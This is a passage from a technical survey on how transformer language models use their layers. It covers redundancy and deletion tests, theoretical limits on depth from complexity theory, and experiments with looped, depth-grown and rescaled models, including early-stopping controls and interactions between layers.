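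The kind of input and the design of the layers evidently influence where redundancy appears and how much of it there is. In ESM3, which reads protein structures as well as sequences, the early layers had the weakest effects. Over the first 60% of its layers, the activations for a protein's sequence closely resembled those for its structure, so these layers may mostly bring the two kinds of input into a common form. Mutation predictions improved mainly after that point. The VGGT vision models also had most of their removable layers early on. In ProGen3, a mixture-of-experts model, the pattern of redundancy didn't get stronger with scale.

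### Problems that need more depth

Average loss doesn't capture one reason to have many layers, which comes from complexity theory. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies two kinds of problem. The first is tracking a state that changes at every step, such as the order of five cups after a series of shuffles. Computer scientists call the general form of this problem recognizing a regular language. The second is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

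Assuming some widely believed conjectures about computation, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve either problem for inputs of every length. Its layers allow only a fixed number of rounds of parallel computation. Making the model wider doesn't help unless the width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

A small amount of extra depth is enough, because a model can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, as with the links in the family stories. It can then combine 1,024 shuffles in 10 rounds instead of 1,023. For networks, let $B_r(i,j)$ be true if a path of at most $2^r$ links leads from $i$ to $j$. Then

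$$B_{r+1}(i,j) \iff \text{there is a } k \text{ with } B_r(i,k) \text{ and } B_r(k,j)$$

and each round doubles the length of path that the model can detect. The number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input size.

Merrill and Sabharwal give constructions with $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers for tracking a state over $n$ steps and $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 18$ layers for a network of $n$ points. By these formulas, 32 layers are enough for 64 steps or 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for about 262,000 steps. (The paper's introduction gives 107 steps for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80 because it doesn't round the logarithms up.) These are proofs that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. The network construction also needs $n^3$ filler tokens, or about two million for 128 points.

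To see what training does find, Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers to track shuffles of five objects, using 100 million sequences. They recorded the longest stretch over which a model stayed at least 95% accurate, and took the best of several runs. The results closely followed

$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8$$

for models with depth $d$ and a width of 512. By this fit, 6 layers can track about 23 steps and 24 layers about 310. Width helped far less. In 6-layer models, each doubling of the width added only about seven steps. If that trend continued, a 6-layer model would need a width of around $2^{49}$ to match the 24-layer one.

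Written reasoning also adds sequential steps, since each new token starts another pass through the layers, but the number of steps must again grow with the problem. Transformers that write only a logarithmic number of tokens stay within the same limits as those that write none. Even transformers with logarithmic depth could not solve some problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, unless another widely believed conjecture is false.

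### Why both can be true

These results don't conflict with the evidence for redundancy, because a scaling law describes the average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a long chain of steps, and a shallower model's loss on that token is 5 nats higher, which a user who needed that answer would notice. The shallower model's average loss rises by only 0.005 nats. That is too small to detect with Liu and colleagues' fit, which misses its data points by about 0.4%, or 0.01 nats at a loss of 2.5.

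A computation can also combine averaging with sequential steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups, with the layers in each group sharing a job. They gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the landmark's name, and then restored one activation at a time to see where this recovered the answer, "Seattle". Restoring activations worked best in two groups of layers, an early one that seems to retrieve facts about the Space Needle and a later one that seems to pick out the city.

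If a 32-layer model had four such groups of eight layers, deleting one layer would make one step a little less accurate, while deleting a whole group would remove a step. Extra layers could enlarge the existing groups, which would slightly improve predictions on all text, or form new groups, which the model would need to carry out longer chains of steps.

Which of these happens may depend on what training rewards. In the shuffling task, a model with too few steps fails outright, and the trained transformers needed 4.8 layers for each doubling of the sequence length, close to the 4 in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. Nobody has reported deleting layers from those models, but they appear to need nearly all of their depth. A missing step rarely does as much harm when a model is predicting ordinary text.

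## Training models to use their depth differently

Tests on a finished model can show how it uses its depth, but not whether different training would have made it use more of it. To find out, researchers have trained models with different proportions, different ways of scaling their layers, and layers that run more than once, then repeated the deletion, swap and lens tests.

### More layers at the same size

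A typical layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights, so a model with $L$ layers has about $12Ld^2$. If the total stays fixed, four times as many layers means half the width. In 2023, Jackson Petty and colleagues trained models that traded width for depth in this way and tested whether they could combine familiar words and structures in new ways. Deeper models did better, but the benefit of each further layer shrank quickly. Csordás and colleagues cite the study more bluntly, saying it found that extra depth doesn't help with such tasks.

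In a comparison like this, the deeper model is also narrower, so depth is not the only difference. A looped model avoids this problem by running the same layers several times. It can have the same width and number of weights as a shallow model but more sequential steps, though it needs more computation.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, trained ordinary and looped models of equal width on about 400 billion tokens. The table shows the models' loss on held-out text and their accuracy on two kinds of task. The "reasoning primitives" are small artificial tasks, such as copying words or finding the value of c given a=3, b=8, c=a.

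| Model | Stored layers | Layers run | Loss (nats) | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 2.2% | 16.6% |
| Whole stack run six times | 4 | 24 | 2.12 | 3.4% | 33.8% |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 2.01 | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Whole stack run twice | 12 | 24 | 2.07 | 3.3% | 41.2% |
| Middle four layers run four times | 12 | 24 | 2.05 | 6.9% | 39.9% |
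| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 13.6% | 34.6% |

With the number of weights fixed, looping consistently helped the four-layer model that Kapl and colleagues trained. Running the whole 12-layer stack twice helped on the primitives but made the loss and the word problems worse, so their conclusion that looping consistently helps doesn't hold for that model. They trained the looped models with the ordinary models' settings, and the looped models might do better with their own.

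Increasing the ordinary model from 12 to 24 layers also doubles the weights in those layers, and it more than doubled the score on word problems. But accuracy on the primitives stayed at about 35%, while the looped models with half as many stored layers reached 40% or more. At least on these tasks, the 24-layer ordinary model didn't learn to use the extra steps it had available.

### Rescaling the late layers

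LayerNorm scaling, Sun and colleagues' remedy for the curse of depth, divides the normalized input of layer $l$ (counting from 1) by $\sqrt{l}$. Late layers then add less to the stream, which grows more slowly. It isn't obvious that this gives them more influence, because their updates may shrink more than the stream does. Suppose that the updates are independent and that layer $l$'s update shrinks from length 1 to $1/\sqrt{l}$. After 63 layers, the stream's squared length is $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{63} \approx 4.7$ instead of 63. The 64th update is then about 6% as long as the stream, compared with 13% without the scaling. Training can offset this by enlarging the late layers' weights, so the calculation only describes the model at the start of training.

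LayerNorm scaling seems to improve models somewhat. *LayerRoPE* compares it with Pre-LN in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, with the learning rate chosen separately for each method. In the largest models, LayerNorm scaling raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 48.0% to 50.9% and lowered perplexity on LAMBADA from 21.0 to 16.7. At 554 million parameters, perplexity also improved, but average accuracy fell from 46.0% to 45.6% because of a large drop on one set of yes/no questions. Peri-Norm, which normalizes each sublayer's output as well as its input, did slightly better than LayerNorm scaling on both measures at the largest size.

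These gains don't appear to come from deeper computation. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* applies three diagnostics to a 24-layer model with LayerNorm scaling and 1.7 billion parameters:

- The depth score, Csordás and colleagues' average layer number weighted by importance, was lower than in the ordinary model.
- Under a tuned lens, the five likeliest tokens matched the final five at earlier layers.
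- When the researchers read answers to a variable-assignment task from intermediate layers, accuracy peaked earlier.

All three results are contrary to the method's purpose, and a smaller, 360-million-parameter model showed the same pattern. The scaled 1.7-billion-parameter model still scored higher than the ordinary one on the reasoning primitives (44.4% against 34.8%), although it scored lower on maths word problems (11.0% against 13.8%). A higher score on a reasoning test is therefore weak evidence that a model uses more of its layers.

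The LayerRoPE method lets training choose the schedule. An ordinary model learns a separate vector of normalization weights for every layer. LayerRoPE learns one shared vector for each place where it normalizes, and multiplies it by a factor that depends on depth:

$$e^{\alpha + \beta\log(l+1)} = e^{\alpha}(l+1)^{\beta}$$

It also rotates the vector by an angle that changes with depth. Apart from the rotation, LayerNorm scaling amounts to fixing $\beta$ at $-\tfrac12$ for a sublayer's input. The learned schedule also shrank the inputs but enlarged the outputs. The variance of the residual stream was 4 to 100 times as high as in the ordinary model, the opposite of what LayerNorm scaling aims for.

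The difference shows in the LayerRoPE experiments, which used very deep, narrow models with 48 to 512 layers but only 18 to 111 million parameters. LayerNorm scaling and Peri-Norm got worse beyond 96 layers, and Post-LN training failed from 192 layers on. LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every depth and kept improving almost steadily up to 512 layers. It still had the lowest loss when each method used its own best learning rate. The extra layers must therefore contribute something, but each also adds about 0.2 million weights. Nobody deleted or swapped layers in these models, so it is unclear whether the extra layers carry out longer chains of steps or make a finer average.

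### Growing a model from the middle

Another approach starts with a shallow model and adds layers during training. A method called MIDAS starts with four layers. At intervals, it copies the block of four layers nearest the middle, inserts the copy next to the original, and continues training, until the model has 24 layers. Each copy starts out identical to the original, but the two diverge as training continues. A variant called LIDAS copies the four layers around the exact middle, even if they belong to two different blocks.

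*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* compares grown and ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Their losses on held-out text were within 0.01 nats of each other. On maths word problems, the ordinary model scored 13.8%, MIDAS 16.1% and LIDAS 18.6%. On the reasoning primitives, the scores were 34.8%, 40.9% and 47.3%. Growing also made training about 29% faster, because the early stages run fewer layers.

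Unlike LayerNorm scaling, growing the models moved computation into the late layers. On variable assignment, the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, whereas the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores, especially on maths.

The grown models became more tolerant of some disturbances and less tolerant of others. Swapping two neighbouring blocks of four layers in the middle reduced their accuracy only a little, while the ordinary model's accuracy fell quickly as the swapped blocks got longer. With blocks of eight, the ordinary model fell to chance and the grown models stayed above it. But reversing four consecutive layers hurt the grown models much more than swapping the same number in pairs, and reversals across the boundary between two blocks hurt them most.

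This is probably because the layers within each block do different things. In the middle of the MIDAS model, the third layer of each block drew directly on almost every earlier layer, and skipping the second layer disrupted the third layer the most. Each block seems to run a similar short sequence of steps, so two blocks can swap places as long as the steps inside each stay in order.

### Running the same layers again

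Looped models run the same layers several times, which enforces the repetition that growing a model only encourages. A model that stores $K$ layers and runs them for $R$ rounds does as much sequential computation as one with $KR$ layers. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, and ALBERT shared its weights across layers in 2019.

Sharing weights makes training less stable, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLoop*, explain. In an ordinary model with $M$ sublayers, a training step changes each sublayer's weights once, and each change affects one place in the stack. The total effect on the output then grows in proportion to $M$. In a loop, the change to a shared sublayer adds up the gradients from $R$ rounds, and the changed weights then act in all $R$ rounds. If these contributions all point the same way, each stored sublayer has $R^2$ times the effect. There are only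 $M/R$ stored sublayers, so the total grows as

$$\frac{M}{R}\times R^2 = MR$$

Li and colleagues compensate by weakening each sublayer relative to the residual connection. This lowered the loss of looped models about the size of GPT-2 small and medium at every loop count above one, but made almost no difference without looping.

Looping also changes how a model uses its layers. Kapl and colleagues found that looped models relied on their late layers about as much as the model grown with LIDAS did, by the same three diagnostics. How well the looped models tolerated swaps depended on which layers looped. In the model that ran one set of four layers six times, swapping even a single layer in the middle did much more damage than in the ordinary model. The model that looped only its middle layers, with separate layers at both ends, was about as tolerant as the ordinary and grown models. Perhaps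 this is because the separate layers process the input tokens and produce the predictions, so the looped layers don't also have to.

If grown models contain near-copies of one sequence of steps, running a block again might help them. Kapl and colleagues tested this by repeating a middle block of four layers without further training. This improved the grown models on several primitives and as much as doubled their accuracy on copying words. One extra pass gave most of the gain, two usually gave the best result, and more than two often made results worse. The ordinary model rarely improved, which fits the earlier finding that repeating layers of Llama2-7B lowered its scores.

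An ordinary model can learn to benefit from a repeated block. When Kapl and colleagues repeated one middle block during the last stage of training, the ordinary model's score on GSM8K maths problems rose from 10.6% to 12.6%, and the LIDAS model's rose from 13.3% to 17.4%.

Results also depend on what a model has to predict. In MoEUT, the looped model that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch, the shared layers contain many small experts. They compared it with a standard transformer of the same size, 244 million parameters, on generated maths questions. In one version the models learned to predict both the question and the answer, and in the other only the answer. The researchers tested them on multiplication and division problems longer than any in training.

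| | Predicts question and answer | Predicts answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Sharing layers helped only when the models didn't have to predict the question. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a question is mostly unpredictable, so modelling it takes up capacity that could go into solving the problem. Both models did use more of their layers on the answer when they didn't have to predict the question, but this observation rests on four examples, and the scores come from a single type of problem. Ordinary pretraining text is also full of unpredictable words, so if this explanation is right, changing the architecture alone may not make a language model compute more deeply.

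### What stopping early measures

A common test of whether a looped model uses its depth is to stop it after fewer rounds and see how much worse it gets. Ha, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, argue that the result mixes several effects. They studied their own 543-million-parameter model, which runs 16 ordinary layers, then block A four times, then block B four times. Each block uses the same weights in every round, so its rounds differ only in their starting state and a learned marker for the round.

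Their main control keeps the number of block runs at eight but repeats one round instead of moving on to the next. The table gives the loss on worked solutions to maths problems.

| What runs after the ordinary layers | Block runs | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 of A, then stop | 1 | 2.64 |
| Round 1 of A, repeated | 8 | 1.96 |
| Rounds 1 to 4 of A, with round 4 repeated | 8 | 2.00 |
| Full model: four rounds of A, then four of B | 8 | 1.22 |

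Stopping after one round raises the loss by 1.43 nats. Repeating the first round eight times recovers 48% of that gap. Using four different rounds of A instead of one makes the loss slightly worse, by 3% of the gap, and bringing in block B recovers the remaining 55%. Ha and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the apparent benefit of depth isn't due to depth. They think the output step works badly after a single run because it has only ever received a residual stream that eight runs have written to.

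That conclusion depends on the definition of depth. In the repeat control, each run of the block starts from the previous run's result, so the model still takes eight steps in sequence. The control doesn't show whether the improvement comes from giving the output step a more familiar input or from the repeated steps themselves. Block B also adds depth in the ordinary sense. The experiment shows more firmly that having different rounds of A adds almost nothing. The share was between −3% and +1% in three versions of the model, all of them undertrained.

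A second control corrects for overconfidence in the predictions made when the model stops early. Ha and colleagues divided all the logits by a single number, the temperature, chosen separately at each depth to minimize the loss. This corrects overconfidence without changing how the tokens rank. It removed 26% of the gap, which overlaps with the shares removed by the other controls.

Ordinary models also become overconfident when they use only their early layers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed almost no temperature correction with all 28 layers, but it needed a temperature of 1.91 with only the first four. This correction removed 16.5% of the damage on general text. Some of the rise in perplexity after pruning may therefore come from overconfidence, which a very short healing run could fix.

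Looped models can use extra rounds to improve their predictions. Huginn, an open model with 3.5 billion parameters, was trained with a random number of rounds, so its output step learned to work at many depths. Extra rounds lowered its loss by 1.83 nats, and none of that reduction was due to temperature. Nearly all of the improvement came within the first 16 rounds, although training used 32 on average.

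### When separate effects don't add up

Single-layer tests can also mislead when layers have been trained to work together. *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Accordion, a mixture-of-experts model with 24 layers, in which layers 7 to 18 can each run twice in a row. The user chooses whether to repeat the first 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 of these layers. Each training step used one of these settings, picked at random, and learned gates control how much each second pass adds.

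After training on 3.6 trillion tokens, repeating all 12 layers raised the average score over 37 benchmarks from 47.1 to 50.1. GSM8K accuracy rose from 53.1% to 61.3%, while the loss on web text fell by only 0.014 nats.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the model at its deepest setting and removed some of the second passes, leaving every first pass in place. The table compares the damage from removing several second passes at once with the sum of the damage from removing each alone, in thousandths of a nat.

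| Second passes removed | Sum of separate effects | Effect together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 7–9 | 24.7 | 8.1 | 33% |
| Layers 10–12 | 19.8 | 3.6 | 18% |
| Layers 13–15 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 15% |
| Layers 16–18 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 29% |
| Layers 7, 11 and 15 | 16.3 | 16.5 | 101% |
| All twelve | 53.3 | 13.4 | 25% |

Removing three adjacent second passes together raises the loss by 15–33% of the sum of their individual effects, whereas the effects of spaced-out removals roughly add up. Removing more passes sometimes does less harm than removing fewer. Removing the second pass of layer 10 alone raises the loss by 7.3 thousandths of a nat, twice as much as removing the second passes of layers 10, 11 and 12 together. Removing all twelve second passes raises the loss less than removing three that are spaced out.

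Much of the damage from a single removal must therefore come from a mismatch with the neighbouring passes rather than from losing what that pass computed. Removing all twelve leaves a path that the model ran regularly in training, so there is no mismatch. Training on the path can't be the whole explanation, because the model never trained with only the second passes of layers 10 to 12 removed. Zhang and colleagues also caution that distance may not be the cause, because the adjacent and spaced groups contain different layers. For example, layers 9 and 10 are adjacent, yet their joint effect was 97% of the sum of their separate effects.

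Su and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they removed whole layers from ordinary models. Removing neighbouring layers together did more damage than removing them separately. In Accordion, a layer that loses its second pass still runs once, so a removal never takes away the layer's whole contribution. Together, the two results mean that ranking layers by single deletions can underestimate or overestimate how much a group of layers contributes.

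### Robustness by design, and its price

A model can also become robust to a disturbance by being trained with it. Random layer dropping works this way, since the model has to predict text with layers missing during training. Ha and colleagues did something similar with their looped model, training it for another 1,000 steps while stopping after a random number of block runs, from one to eight. After this training, stopping after one run raised the loss by 0.12 nats, down from 1.40. The same amount of extra training at full depth hardly changed the 1.40-nat increase.

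This training made the full model worse, raising its loss at eight runs from 1.44 to 1.58 nats. The model was also robust only at depths that occurred in training. In a separate experiment, stopping after one run raised the loss of a model trained with five to eight runs by 1.23 nats, almost as much as for a model trained only with eight (1.30).

Training one model for several settings seems to hurt performance much less with Accordion. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller version with 1.6 billion parameters and compared it with separate models, each trained for a single setting. With equal amounts of training text, its loss was within 0.003 nats of theirs at all three settings tested. That difference is small, but repeating all 12 layers lowered the smaller version's loss by only about 0.010 nats. Accordion's task is also easier than that of Ha and colleagues' model, because Accordion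 always runs all 24 layers and only the second passes are optional.

If every layer contributes something that the others don't, deleting any one of them harms the model, so some trade-off between using layers well and tolerating their loss is unavoidable. Consistent with this, the grown models did better on reasoning tasks but lost more accuracy when the late layers were missing. The trade-off doesn't extend to every disturbance, though. The same grown models tolerated swaps of whole blocks better than the ordinary model did, and looping only the middle layers increased the use of late layers without making single swaps more harmful.

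Huginn benefits greatly from depth and also strongly damps noise. When Ha and colleagues added noise one tenth as long as the residual stream, the disturbance shrank by about 11% per round, which would leave about a sixth of it after 16 rounds. In their own model, the disturbance grew by 7% each time a block ran. Training that model with random depths reduced the growth only to 5%, so random depth alone probably doesn't explain Huginn's damping. Huginn is also much larger than their model and has a different design, and Ha and colleagues don't settle on a cause.
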